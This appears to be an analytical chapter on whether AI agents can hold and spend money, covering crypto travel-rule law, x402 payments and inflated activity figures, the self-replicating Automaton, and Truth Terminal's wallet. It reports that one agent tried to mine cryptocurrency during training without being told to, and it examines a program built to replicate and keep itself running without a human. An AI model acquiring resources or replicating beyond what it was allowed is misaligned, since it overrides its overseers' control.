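### What must accompany a transfer

The travel rule began with bank payments. According to 21 Analytics, which sells software for complying with the rule, the United States adopted its version in 1995, and in 2019 FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, clarified how its regulations apply to virtual currency businesses. FATF's Recommendation 16 sets the international standard for the information in payment messages. FATF extended Recommendation 15, which covers new technologies, to crypto assets and VASPs in October 2018 and added the details in June 2019. Together, the two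 recommendations require VASPs and financial institutions to obtain and hold information about the payer and the payee, and to transmit it immediately and securely.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1113* (2023) has the most detailed list. An exchange that sends crypto assets for a customer must supply:

- the payer's name
- the payer's blockchain address, and the payer's account number if the transfer uses an account
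- the payer's postal address, identity document number and customer number, or else the date and place of birth
- the payee's name
- the payee's blockchain address, and any account number

A company's official identification code must go too, if the customer has provided one and the message has a field for it.

The exchange sends this data in a separate message, before the transfer or at the same time. None of it goes on the blockchain, where anyone could read it.

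### One transfer between two exchanges

Suppose Maria has an account at an exchange in Lisbon and wants to send 1,500 euros' worth of USDC to Jonas, whose account is at an exchange in Berlin. Maria enters the deposit address Jonas gave her, and the Lisbon exchange asks for his name. The exchange already has Maria's details, and European law treats the check it made when she opened her account as sufficient verification.

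The Lisbon exchange then has to find the Berlin one, which can be the hardest step because an address doesn't show which firm, if any, holds its key. It can ask Maria, look for a label from an analytics company, or ask the members of a messaging network whether the address is theirs. It also has to confirm that the firm that answers is the Berlin exchange, because it is about to send that firm Maria's personal details.

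The Lisbon exchange then sends the message. European law doesn't prescribe a technology for this and leaves the industry to develop compatible systems. The Berlin exchange compares the name in the message with the name on the account behind the address. Each exchange also checks the other's customer against sanctions lists. If either exchange finds a problem at this stage, the coins have not yet left Lisbon.

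The Lisbon exchange signs the blockchain transaction only after this, because the law forbids it to start a transfer before complying. The coins arrive within minutes, and the Berlin exchange matches them to the message and credits Jonas. Both firms must keep the data for five years, and a country may extend this by up to five more.

If the coins arrive without a message, the Berlin exchange must send them back or ask for the missing data before Jonas can use the money. If a firm repeatedly leaves out the data, the exchange must warn the firm, restrict business with it or stop dealing with it, and report the failure to a supervisor.

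### Thresholds in three legal systems

FATF lets countries set a threshold of 1,000 dollars or euros. Below it, names and blockchain addresses must still accompany a transfer, but firms don't have to verify them unless they suspect a crime. The American threshold is higher. According to FinCEN's *Funds “Travel” Regulations* (2010), the rule covers only transfers of 3,000 dollars or more. BankersOnline's *Records to be made and retained by financial institutions* reproduces the legal text, which gives the same figure. The parallel record-keeping rule in eCFR's *Records to be made and retained by banks* also uses it.

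| | FATF standard | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers that need the full data | above 1,000 dollars or euros, if a country wants a minimum | all | 3,000 dollars or more |
| Smaller transfers | names and addresses, usually unverified | no exception | no federal duty to send data |
| Payee's name | always | always | only if the sending firm received it |
| Transfer to or from a self-custodied wallet | firm collects the data from its own customer | the same, plus an ownership check above 1,000 euros | firm keeps its own record from 3,000 dollars |

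The American text has no special provision for self-custodied wallets. It requires a firm to include the data in an order it sends to another financial institution, and a self-custodied wallet is not held at one. The firm must still record its own customer's name and address, the amount and the date.

The European Union has no minimum, partly because of software. The regulation's preamble warns that criminals can use automated processes and single-use addresses to split a large transfer into many small ones. It also says that volatile prices make it hard to tell when linked transfers reach a given total.

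Because the rule has no minimum, it also affects harmless programs. Suppose an agent uses its owner's European exchange account to buy data at 2 cents a query, 1,000 times a day, from a seller with an account at another exchange. The payments would total 20 euros a day, and the owner's name would have to accompany each one. The regulation reduces this burden by letting the exchange put many transfers from one payer into a single file with one set of identifying data. If the agent and the seller both used self-custodied wallets, the rule wouldn't apply.

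FATF (2025) also revised the international standard, Recommendation 16, to standardise the data for cross-border payments above 1,000 dollars or euros between individuals. The data will consist of name, address and date of birth. The revision covers payments through financial firms, not direct transfers between wallets. Countries have until the end of 2030 to apply the changes, and FATF (2026) began consulting on guidance for them in June.

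### Four payments under European law

Suppose Maria sends 1,500 euros' worth of USDC from her own self-custodied wallet to her account at an exchange in Lisbon. No other firm is involved, so the exchange receives no travel rule message. It must record Maria as both payer and payee, and because the amount is above 1,000 euros, it must also assess whether she owns or controls the wallet.

*A deep dive into self-hosted wallet transaction requirements under the EU TFR*, by Notabene, another seller of travel-rule software, lists methods that the European Banking Authority (EBA) accepts. Maria could show the address on screen, with or without a member of staff present, or the exchange could use analytical tools. She could also send a small amount that the exchange has specified, or use her wallet to sign a short text from the exchange, which then checks the signature as a node would check a payment's.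 Signing takes seconds and costs no gas, since nothing goes on the blockchain. According to Notabene's *EBA's new Travel Rule guidelines for crypto transfers* (2024), the EBA had considered requiring two methods but settled on one by default, as Notabene had argued it should.

If Maria sends 900 euros from the same wallet, the exchange must collect the same data and be able to identify the transfer individually, but it doesn't routinely have to check who owns the wallet. A long series of 900-euro deposits would still leave a complete record, and the exchange must consider stricter checks when it sees an unusual pattern.

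The full procedure applies to a transfer of 1,500 euros between two European exchanges, as it did for Maria and Jonas. If Maria's exchange were American, federal law wouldn't require it to send any names, because the sum is well under 3,000 dollars. Jonas's exchange in Berlin would still need them, so he would have to wait until it got the data from Maria's exchange, which could refuse to provide it.

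The regulation expressly excludes transfers between persons when no crypto firm is involved, so if Maria sends Jonas 1,500 euros from her self-custodied wallet to his, nobody collects a name. It also excludes software developers, internet providers and cloud companies whose products make such transfers possible, as long as they don't carry out transfers themselves.

### Whose name goes in the field

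The rule is harder to apply when a program controls the sending wallet. European law defines the payer as "a person" who holds an account, a blockchain address or a device and allows a transfer from it. A company can count as a person but software can't, so the exchange needs the name of a person or company instead.

In most arrangements that developers use today, the payer can reasonably be identified. A developer who keeps a copy of the program's private key holds the address and has allowed the program to spend from it. The owner of a smart-contract wallet can cancel the program's key at any time, so the owner allows each payment the program makes. With Coinbase for Agents, the money is in a customer's account, and the customer is the payer.

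The definition works badly for a program that runs in an enclave with the only copy of its key, because no person can sign for the address. The developer wrote and launched the program, and could perhaps switch it off, but can't approve or refuse a particular payment. The definition falls back on the person who orders or initiates the transfer only when there is no account, address or device. Here there is an address, so it is unclear who meets the definition. A court might well choose whoever launched the program or profits from it, but it would have to stretch the wording.

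Suppose a program in an enclave pays Jonas 900 euros for editing work, and he receives the money at his Berlin exchange. The exchange needs the payer's name, address and other details, and it will usually ask Jonas for them. He might give the developer's name if he knows it, or the name on the program's website. The exchange doesn't normally have to verify his answer, so it may end up with a name in its files that nobody has checked. FATF's guidance agrees that verification isn't normally required, according to 21 Analytics. If Jonas doesn't know who the payer is, the exchange has to decide whether to keep asking or send the money back.

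At 1,500 euros, the exchange must also assess whether Jonas controls the sending address. He doesn't, and the regulation doesn't specify what should happen next. In *CASP Travel Rule Application* (2025), the industry associations Adan, CryptoUK and GDF asked the authorities to confirm that exchanges have no legal duty to check ownership or identity when the wallet belongs to a third party. They asked a year after the EBA published guidelines meant to clarify the matter, so exchanges probably still handle these payments in different ways.

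If the program works for Jonas and sends 1,500 euros to his own account, it can pass the ownership check for him by signing a message, which takes a fraction of a second. Unlike most checks that regulated firms make, this one tests for a key rather than a face or a document. Passing it convinces the exchange that the wallet belongs to Jonas, but doesn't get the program an account of its own.

American law comes closer to describing a software agent, because it distinguishes the person who places a payment order from the person whose payment it is. If a non-bank firm knows that the two are different, and the person it is dealing with isn't an established customer, it must record the second person's taxpayer number, or a passport or similar number. An owner who has an agent make a payment fits this rule, except that the law is written for two people.

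### How far the rule is in force

In FATF's 2026 survey, 91 of 109 jurisdictions had passed a law to implement the travel rule, 11 were working on one, and seven had done neither. The share with a law rose from 73 per cent in 2025 to 83 per cent, but about half of that increase is due to a change in which jurisdictions answered. Six more jurisdictions had a law, and the survey counted eight fewer jurisdictions overall.

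Far fewer have enforced it. Of the 91 jurisdictions, 55 hadn't issued any findings or directives on the rule, or taken any enforcement or other supervisory action on it. That is 60 per cent, although the report's summary calls it "almost half". The year before, the figure was 50 of 85, according to *FATF’s latest report reveals global challenges implementing AML/CTF measures for virtual assets*, by the Australian law firm Hall & Wilcox. The number of jurisdictions that had acted therefore rose only from 35 to 36, so FATF is generous to describe the results as progress.

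FATF suggests that many of the laws are too new, and that supervisors may be helping firms comply or still working on cases. This is plausible for laws passed in the past year or two, but 65 jurisdictions already had a law in 2024. If the same governments answered each time, at least 29 of them have had one for about two years without using it.

As with licensing, FATF's assessments were less favourable than the survey. Assessors rate each country on nine requirements for crypto assets, one of which covers preventive measures, including the travel rule. Only 43 of 149 countries met or mostly met that requirement, the fewest for any of the nine. This is an imperfect measure of compliance with the travel rule, because the requirement also includes customer checks and some of the assessments are several years old.

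### Why one side is not enough

A licence or an account check works even if only one country requires it, because it involves only one firm. The travel rule needs the firms at both ends of a transfer to cooperate. If the Lisbon exchange sends coins to an exchange in a country with no such law, that exchange may have no system to receive Maria's details and no obligation to protect them. When coins come from that exchange, they arrive without names, and the Lisbon exchange has to ask for them from a firm that has no duty to reply.

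The industry, including Notabene, calls this the "sunrise issue" because the rule takes effect at different times in different places, as sunrise does. If the two exchanges in each transfer were in countries picked at random from the 109, both would be in countries with a law in about 70 per cent of transfers ((91 ÷ 109)²), and in countries that had also taken supervisory action in about 11 per cent ((36 ÷ 109)²). The real figures are probably higher, because most trading takes place in large markets, which are more likely to have regulated it.

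A firm that complies also bears costs that its competitors avoid. According to FATF, the offshore exchanges that undercut others on price can also escape the travel rule by incorporating in countries with weak supervision or routing customers' business through them. A strict exchange can refuse to deal with these offshore exchanges, but it then loses the customers who want to send money to them.

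### Privacy

Under the rule, Maria's exchange sends her name and either her home address or her birth date to a company in Berlin that she has never dealt with. Banks share similar data, but bank statements are private, while anyone can look up the history of a blockchain address. When Maria proves that a self-custodied wallet is hers, the exchange can link her to every payment the wallet has made, and so can anyone who steals the exchange's records.

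Ledger Insights' *EU Banking Authority crypto AML rules penalize self hosted wallets, DeFi* (2024) objects to a related set of EBA guidelines that treat transfers to self-custodied wallets as high risk. The resulting checks can include questions about a customer's income and wealth, which the article calls invasive. Adan, CryptoUK and GDF add that disproportionate burdens may drive business underground or to unregulated platforms, where supervisors would learn nothing about it. These groups represent firms that pay for compliance, so they have an interest in lighter rules, but FATF's evidence on offshore exchanges suggests that some customers do move to exchanges with weaker checks.

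The European Union answers that fighting money laundering is an important public interest, and that the regulation bars firms from using the data commercially and requires them to delete it after five years unless national law provides otherwise. The EU also accepts that strict checks can push people underground, and gives this as a reason not to require verification of many ordinary payments of up to 1,000 euros. The ownership check for self-custodied wallets also starts above that amount. But the duty to collect names for crypto transfers has no such exception.

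These protections weaken when the data leaves Europe. The regulation's preamble acknowledges that an exchange may sometimes be unable to send the data lawfully because other countries have different privacy laws. The exchange must then decide whether to make the transfer without the data, so obeying the privacy law can mean refusing a customer's payment. The European Union's rules for self-custodied wallets may also change. The regulation gave the European Commission until 1 July 2026 to assess whether these wallets need further measures, including restrictions on transfers to and from them.

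## Earning and spending without leaving the blockchain

The landlord in the earlier example wanted a bank transfer, so the program had to use a person's account. If every supplier accepted tokens and customers paid in tokens, the program would never need a bank or an exchange, and neither customer checks nor the travel rule would apply to its money. This would require suppliers willing to take money from a program and customers who want what it sells.

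### How a website charges a program

The best-known method for charging software in stablecoins is x402, which Coinbase engineers published in May 2025. It is meant to let AI agents buy data and computing without opening an account with each supplier (Reppel, Caspers and colleagues, 2025). The name comes from the web status code 402, "Payment Required", which had long been reserved but hardly used.

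A program that needs the text of a web page might find a service that extracts it for one cent. The program requests the text from the service's server, which replies with the HTTP code 402 and the price, token, blockchain and seller's address. If the price fits its budget, the program signs an authorisation for 0.01 USDC and repeats the request with the signature attached. This type of authorisation lets someone else submit the payment and cover the gas.

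The server can check and submit the payment itself, or have a go-between firm called a facilitator do both. The facilitator confirms that the signed payment matches the price notice, sends it to the blockchain and pays the gas. The server then returns the text with a receipt. The whole exchange takes two round trips between program and server, according to Polygon, a blockchain network with its own facilitators. Cloudflare's *x402* notes that the program needs no account or API key, the code that online services issue to registered customers.

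The seller learns only the buyer's address and gets a payment that the buyer can't dispute. The buyer risks paying and receiving nothing, but this hardly matters when the payment is one cent.

Reppel and colleagues put the gas for such a payment on Base, Coinbase's low-cost network, at less than a hundredth of a cent. The real cost has been higher. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026), Ling, Zhou and colleagues estimate that gas for 136.7 million payments on Base cost 355,583 dollars, or about a quarter of a cent each. That is far below the 30 cents a card processor might charge, but the payments are tiny too. According to *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), by the blockchain data company Bitquery, gas came to about a fifth of the typical payment on Base in August 2026. Facilitators mostly cover this cost, but they could stop doing so.

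One facilitator handled 64 per cent of the payments that Ling and colleagues counted on Base. It doesn't need to know who is paying, but if it refused an address, the owner couldn't pay many sellers until those sellers switched facilitator. Circle, which issues USDC, has more control. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), written for the analytics company TRM Labs, traced money through x402 on three blockchains and found that 99.6 per cent of it was USDC. A program on Circle's deny-list couldn't pay in USDC through any facilitator.

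The seller's choice of address can also bring identity rules back. If a European seller gave out a deposit address at an exchange, the exchange would have to collect the payer's name even for a one-cent payment, because the EU's travel rule has no minimum. A seller avoids this by receiving payments in a self-custodied wallet and moving the money to the exchange in bulk, in the seller's own name.

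### What a program can buy with tokens

Most of what is for sale is online services, delivered over the same connection as the bill. *AI agents are starting to buy things. But how much?* cites Firecrawl, which extracts web pages for a cent a query, Browserbase, which sells browser sessions, and Freepik, which generates images. Another company, Merit Systems, combines business data from several suppliers and sells it for a few cents a request to sales teams whose agents pay automatically. Firecrawl, Browserbase and Freepik also take cards, so x402 mainly saves new buyers from signing up for a subscription. Buyers can also get servers, AI models and domain names through Conway, a company discussed below.

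Ordinary merchants have begun to accept these payments. On 11 August 2026, Coinbase announced that its business customers could take payments from AI agents (PYMNTS, *Coinbase Enables Businesses to Get Paid by AI Agents*, 2026). The service has more than 5,000 companies, and agents use the same checkout as everyone else (Bacudo, *Coinbase adds AI agent & USDT payments for merchants*, 2026). Its payment links, checkouts and invoices had processed just over 100,000 payments by then, or about 20 per company, so few of these merchants can have done much trade in tokens.

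All these sellers have bills to pay. Firecrawl has staff, and a Coinbase merchant probably owes rent and tax, so they or a payment firm must convert the USDC into ordinary money. The program doesn't need an off-ramp because its supplier uses one, and the identity check falls on a company that can pass it. This helps the program a great deal, but it also means that what it can buy depends on firms that regulators can reach.

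Some of the largest firms refuse AI agents regardless of how they pay. Meta launched Muse, an agent that can shop online, on 8 September 2026, and Amazon blocked it two weeks later. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Amazon complained that Meta never gave notice and that Muse doesn't identify itself as an AI agent while browsing. Meta answers that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods and that the user approves every purchase, but Amazon can't verify approvals made inside Meta's product. JPMorgan Chase has barred outside agents from its customers' accounts, also over identity and liability.

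x401, from the identity company Proof, lets a website require evidence of who an agent works for before approving a transaction. The evidence is tied to a government identity document and a biometric signature. If large retailers adopted x401, they would turn away a program with no person behind it, even if it had enough money to pay and the law didn't require them to check. An agent with a verified owner could still shop there.

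### How many of the payments are real

The blockchain's public record makes x402 payments easy to count, but the same payment type has many other uses. Bitquery's total of 2.6 billion dollars for August 2026 covers every payment of this type on five blockchains. About 88 per cent of that went through a single contract that moves USDC from one blockchain to another. Without that contract the total was 317 million dollars, which still includes tens of millions that went to a trading venue on Polygon.

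Ling and colleagues counted a payment on Base only if one of 30 known facilitators had submitted it. This narrower definition cut the value over the 280 days to 23 June 2026 from 772 million dollars to 44.1 million. They then looked for related wallets, mostly ones funded by the same address, and sorted the 136.7 million payments by who sent and received them.

| Who paid whom | Share of payments | Share of money |
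|---|---|---|
| A wallet paid itself, or the money only circled within a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Payer and payee belonged to one linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| The payee was outside any group found | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets made almost all the payments to self. They made 27 million, mostly in November 2025, and all three stopped within the same two seconds. The largest example in the second row is a service called lnpay. Somebody gave 337 wallets 40 or 50 USDC each, and those wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's address. About 98 per cent of the 415,765 dollars it received went back to the original funder.

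Faking activity costs the faker almost nothing because the facilitator pays the gas fees. Ling and colleagues add that rewards are linked to the activity count, which gives people a reason to inflate it.

The second row is the hardest to judge because a company that keeps wallets for thousands of customers also funds them all from one place. Some of these payments could therefore reflect real customers whose purchases the company settles in its own books, so Ling and colleagues call only the first row fictitious. They put independent trade between 187,861 dollars, the sum that demonstrably went from unlinked payers to sellers in a public catalogue, and 20.3 million, the sum they could not prove was faked. The upper figure is probably too high, because a statistical model they trained on human judgements flagged 88 per cent of the payers in the third row as behaving like the manufactured ones.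 They warn, though, that the people who labelled the examples may share a bias about what fake traffic looks like.

Hodge used a different method and got a similar result. Starting with 198.9 million payments made since May 2025, worth 52.7 million dollars, Hodge removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers, which left 25.6 million dollars. Hodge estimated that AI agents, as opposed to simple scripts, accounted for between 0.6 and 7.5 per cent of this, or roughly 150,000 to 1.9 million dollars over 16 months. Hodge acknowledges that both tests assume an agent pays varying amounts, so they miss an agent that buys the same thing every day.

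The difference between a script and an agent matters less for the argument about identity checks than it does to Hodge, because a script that pays for data with no name attached is also software spending money. The self-dealing matters more, because it produces payments without a customer. Earlier estimates also found a lot of it. The research firm Four Pillars cites figures from the data company Artemis, which classed 64 per cent of x402 transactions from November 2025 to early February 2026 as "gamed". Artemis keeps the details of its method secret so that cheats can't work around it, but this means nobody else can check it. CryptoRank's *Analysts temper hype on x402, agentic AI commerce growth* compared three figures for the same 30-day period: 24 million dollars from the protocol's own website, about 3 million from the data company Allium and less than 2 million from Artemis.

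### What the sellers earn

A program that supports itself with tokens has to sell as well as buy, but this market has few sellers, and most have earned little. Coinbase runs a catalogue of services for agents. In June 2026 it listed 25,163 offers payable on Base, but Ling and colleagues traced them to only 811 receiving addresses, because two operators had generated more than three-quarters of the listings from templates. Those two had together earned about $2,234. Of the 811 addresses, 624 had ever received a payment, with a median total of $3.96, and 249 had received at least $10. When the researchers contacted the 910 websites in the catalogue, only 474 still replied with a price.

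Bitquery's figures for August are no better. The median seller among the 54,383 addresses that received a payment on Base collected 2.50 dollars. Fewer than 6 per cent of July's sellers received anything in August.

Busy sellers were much more likely to keep trading. Of the roughly 1,300 that took ten or more payments in July, about three-quarters were still trading a month later, and among the 95 that took a thousand or more, 97 per cent were. Most of the others were probably experiments that their makers dropped. But a payment count doesn't prove that a seller has customers. One wallet on Base bought something from a single address every third of a second for 52 days, making 13.2 million purchases at about 0.7 cents each. The blockchain doesn't record who controls a wallet, so one person may control both addresses.

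### The Automaton

On 17 February 2026, Sigil Wen, who is building a company called Conway, announced the Automaton, a program meant to cover its own costs. Wen called it "the first AI that earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human", CryptoRank reported. Anyone can download its code.

A person starts the program and gives it a name, a first instruction and its creator's address. According to Conway Research's *Automaton*, the program then generates an Ethereum wallet and signs a message with the wallet's key, and Conway's system gives it an API key in return. The program can then rent Linux servers, use leading AI models and register domains, paying in stablecoins. The claim that it needs no identity check is accurate for Conway's own sign-up, which requires no name or document.

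An automaton uses the best models while it has enough money. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model, drops less important tasks and then looks for any source of revenue. It stops when the balance reaches zero. A successful automaton can copy itself by renting another server and funding a new wallet for the copy from its own balance. An automaton with 100 dollars that spends 5 dollars a day can last 20 days. If it gives half its money to a copy with the same costs, each can last 10 days.

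An automaton gets its servers, models and domains through one supplier, Conway Cloud. Wen wrote on the project's page that he had bought more physical servers for it. So one company, with a publicly known founder, can cancel an automaton's API key, refuse its payment or switch off its server, and a court could order it to do any of these. If the automaton runs on Conway's machine, Conway may also be able to copy the private key to its wallet, as the owner of any rented server could with a key file stored there.

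Conway also depends on suppliers. Three of the four models it listed came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which don't release those models for others to run. If those companies cut Conway off, every automaton would lose access to them at once. Domain registrars must record contact details for whoever registers a name, so somebody's details must be on file for each website an automaton opens.

A developer can get around some of this because the licence lets anyone change the code. They could run the program on a home computer with a downloadable model and connect it to other suppliers. The program would then depend on the developer's machine and electricity, and the electricity bill would still have to be paid in the usual way.

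Conway Research gives no figure for what any automaton has earned. The phrase "earn its own existence" describes the rule that a program stops when it has no money, which applies whether or not any program has ever earned enough to keep running. The project's page opens with the complaint that the most intelligent system ever built can't buy a 5-dollar server. An automaton can buy one from Conway, but by Bitquery's figures, the median seller on Base would have needed two months of sales to pay for it.

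### Seventy-nine days on 30 dollars a day

In *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, an agent called Sami, writing as samiopenlife, reports running on a budget of $30 a day, which paid for the AI model. The total spent is 79 times $30, so it looks like the budget rather than a metered bill. Sami's one paid job, in the second week, was to build a bot for a client.

Sami then tried five other ways to find more work, all of which had failed within the first 40 days. The programmers' blogging site dev.to banned its account after about a month of regular articles, and the Japanese site Zenn suspended it. Neither gave a reason. Another site limited how often Sami could post. On NEAR Agent Market, where agents bid for jobs, buyers rejected every bid, and a listing on a similar site, ClawGig, brought no work.

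Two sites refused to let the agent publish, and two marketplaces had no buyer for it, but no payment failed. Sami has since tried to sell a $5 collection of essays through Ko-fi, an ordinary website for supporting creators, and would have to sell six copies a day to cover its budget.

This is an anecdote told by the agent itself, or by whoever runs it, and it ends with an appeal for money. Nobody has compared Sami with an agent that used a stronger model, a better plan or a human salesperson. The account does show that someone other than Sami's one client put in about 2,320 of the 2,370 dollars, so the agent stops if that person stops paying.

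Sami's budget also shows roughly how small the whole market is. Hodge estimates that agents move about 5,000 to 11,000 dollars a month through x402. At 900 dollars a month each, that would keep 6 to 12 agents like Sami running if they captured every payment and had no other costs. Under Hodge's looser test, the average would be about 120,000 dollars a month, enough for about 130 such agents.

### Being allowed to pay and finding customers

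x402 has largely removed the payment obstacle for programs that buy data, computing and model use from willing sellers, and they can make these purchases without anyone checking their identity. It has done little about firms such as Amazon that want to know whom an agent represents, and nothing about suppliers that want bank money. People who promote wallets for agents tend to treat payment as the obstacle, and Reppel and colleagues call the lack of a suitable payment system one of the major roadblocks to fully autonomous AI.

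Finding customers is a separate difficulty. Sami would have had only one client even without identity checks. A program that sells web queries at a cent each needs 3,000 sales a day, or 90,000 a month, to cover costs of 30 dollars a day. Only 95 of the 80,642 sellers that Bitquery recorded on Base in July received at least 1,000 payments, although its records for that month are incomplete. A program could charge more, but only for something that a buyer with an equally capable AI model couldn't easily do alone. Better models may not help, since buyers will have them too.

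Mining brings in tokens without a customer, but it takes a lot of computing power. In March 2026 Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reported that an agent built by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba had tried to mine cryptocurrency during its training without being told to. The attempt set off security alarms, and the researchers tightened the agent's restrictions. The incident is evidence that an agent can try to make money unprompted, but this one relied on computers and electricity that belonged to someone else.

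A program can now spend tokens on much of what it needs to keep running, but there is little evidence that any program has earned enough from strangers to cover those costs. The money usually comes from the program's developer. The main exception is gifts of tokens, which strangers have sent to AI accounts that had nothing to sell.

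## Wallets linked to AI accounts: Truth Terminal and Grok

Premise 5 is that the program, not a person behind it, decides what happens to its money. Two AI accounts on the social network X have held enough cryptocurrency to test this. Truth Terminal, a chatbot built by the New Zealand designer Andy Ayrey, held tokens worth about $43 million on paper in January 2025, and crypto sites called it the first AI millionaire. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had a wallet that sent a stranger tokens worth about $174,000 in May 2026. In both cases the tokens came from people, and a person or a firm could have stopped the wallet from paying.

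### A chatbot that asked for money

In 2024 Ayrey had two copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, talk to each other without a human. They held about 9,000 conversations, according to the online magazine Pirate Wires, which interviewed him. In one, the models made up a mock religion around an obscene picture from the early web.

Ayrey then trained a chatbot on his own exchanges with Claude, starting from a model that Meta lets anyone download. He wanted a copy of himself, but because of a mistake in his code, most of the training data was exchanges in which Claude had refused him something. The chatbot turned out crude, funny and obsessed with the picture. In July 2024 he gave it an account on X, where it gained 8,000 followers in a week.

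Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, was one of Truth Terminal's earliest followers. The bot posted that the two were discussing whether he would buy it, and he offered a grant instead. It replied that it needed a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for further training, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", and a stipend for Ayrey. Ettinger reports in *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become* that Andreessen agreed and sent 0.866 bitcoin, then worth just over $50,000.

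Andreessen later described the deal on his firm's podcast, and ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024) gives a translated transcript. The bot had been claiming to own a Bitcoin wallet when it had none, and Ayrey then set one up for it. Andreessen said sending the grant to the bot was in practice the same as sending it to Ayrey. Afterwards, he said, the bot bargained with Ayrey and paid him $1,000 to build it a tool for posting images.

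This is the closest Truth Terminal came to buying something. In its messages, the bot requested the tool and agreed a price with Ayrey, who delivered it. But Ayrey, the seller, had also set up the buyer's wallet. Ettinger found that whoever controlled the wallet had moved most of the bitcoin through a series of other wallets, but Ettinger could not tell whether the bot had any part in that.

The grant did not need cryptocurrency either. Andreessen knew who Ayrey was and could have paid him by bank transfer.

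### GOAT, and the gifts that followed

A memecoin is a token with no use beyond the joke or name attached to it. Websites such as Pump.fun, on the Solana blockchain, let anyone make one in a few clicks. Truth Terminal had been posting about a creature called Goatseus Maximus, and around 10 October 2024 someone issued a token with that name, GOAT for short. The bot endorsed it almost immediately.

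*AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* (The Block, 2024) and *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) trace GOAT to an anonymous developer, although people often wrongly credit the bot with creating it. Andreessen has denied any connection with the token. According to The Information, Ayrey had not prompted the bot's endorsement, and GOAT's market value passed 500 million dollars in ten days. It later peaked at 1.3 billion dollars.

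That figure is the price of one GOAT multiplied by the number in existence, and other people owned almost all of them. A widely shared post on X nevertheless claimed that the AI was essentially worth $150 million. When Ettinger checked that week, the bot's wallet held just under $500,000, about 0.2% of GOAT's market value at the time.

After a user prompted it, Truth Terminal posted a Solana address on 12 October, and people began sending tokens there. Arkham, a company that analyses blockchain data, reported in *Terminal Of Truths* (2024) that on 15 October the wallet held 1.93 million GOAT worth about 635,000 dollars, out of total holdings of 656,000 dollars. By 24 October it held about 1.4 million dollars in GOAT and 8 million in other tokens, according to the crypto news site Unchained.

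Most of those other tokens were gifts from fans and scammers, who made thousands of memecoins in the bot's honour and sent some to its wallet, hoping that the attention would raise the price. Someone who has just created a billion tokens can give away a million at almost no cost, and the rest may become valuable if the bot mentions them. Blockworks called this "cheap advertising". It worked for Fartcoin, which was inspired by one of the bot's posts and reached a market value of 2.4 billion dollars in January 2025.

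Ettinger quotes a sceptic who pointed out that none of this money was trading profit from Andreessen's 50,000 dollars. This matters because Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, has proposed judging an AI by whether it can make a million dollars, and Truth Terminal was given its million.

Arkham concluded that crypto can serve as the "native banking rails" for AI and bypass the identity checks that keep software from holding capital. The gifts partly support this, since thousands of strangers sent cryptocurrency to a chatbot without anyone asking for a name, and no bank would have accepted Fartcoin. But Arkham also says that the bot relied on people to set up the wallet, and those people could spend its contents.

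### Who controlled the wallet and the posts

On 23 October 2024, Truth Terminal posted, "I have no personal autonomy, because I have no wallet." Brian Armstrong of Coinbase replied that it seemed to have one that its human creator fully controlled, and asked whether that was accurate. The bot answered by asking him what species Russell was. Traders guessed that Russell was Armstrong's dog, and the price of a memecoin called RUSSELL jumped.

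Ayrey said that he controlled the wallet and planned to transfer it to a legal entity, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. If holding money means being able to sign a payment, Truth Terminal did not hold it, because it could spend nothing without Ayrey's permission. In mid-October he was still planning to connect the bot to its wallet so that it could read its balance.

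The posts are a harder case than the wallet because they moved far more money than the wallet ever held. Ayrey said the bot writes all its own posts and that he does not insert messages into its prompts. But he also had the account's login details, watched it in real time and, by his own count, had deleted two posts. He told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that he chooses among the branches the model produces, which are different ways of continuing the same text. He told Pirate Wires there were things he does not let it post.

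These statements are compatible because the model wrote the words and Ayrey decided which of them the public saw. A person who chooses one of several drafts many times a day can greatly influence what an account says without writing any of the posts.

On 20 October Truth Terminal misspelled a word, and many followers took this as proof that a person was typing. GOAT fell by nearly 60 per cent to 21 cents the next day, which cut the value of the wallet's GOAT from about 1 million dollars to about 400,000. Ayrey explained that the model's spelling gets worse the longer it reads X, because it imitates what it reads. This is plausible, and a typo is poor evidence either way, but the price depended on traders believing that the bot wrote its own posts, which nobody could check.

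Ayrey also owned 1.25 million GOAT, then worth about $490,000. He therefore selected the posts while holding a stake in a token whose price those posts moved. He said he had not traded any of it and promised not to trade on inside knowledge.

Strangers also influenced the bot. It once posted about a token after an account threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that a man in Australia had hacked him and was cheating people who bought tokens. Although the bot's wealth came from crypto, Ayrey himself eventually decided to reduce its dealings with crypto accounts and built a filter to do so.

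### Forty-three million dollars on paper

By January 2025, the wallet linked to Truth Terminal held more than 500 kinds of memecoin with a paper value of 43 million dollars, according to *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* (Vasileva, 2025). More than 25 million of that came from a single gift of 90,000 BORI tokens, valued at nearly 280 dollars each. Another 7.4 million was in Fartcoin, and about 10 million was in hundreds of other tokens.

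Vasileva thought the tokens could not easily be sold without essentially killing the projects behind them, since a large holding sells for much less than the last price in a thin market. No one could therefore have spent the full 43 million.

The wallet made its one large sale on 21 January 2025, when an anonymous buyer took about 15 million of its roughly 20 million Fartcoin in a private deal outside the exchanges. At the prices of the time, selling that many tokens into a pool holding $10 million would have brought in only about $6.8 million. Jakobson reported in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* that Ayrey made it a condition that the buyer hold the tokens responsibly.

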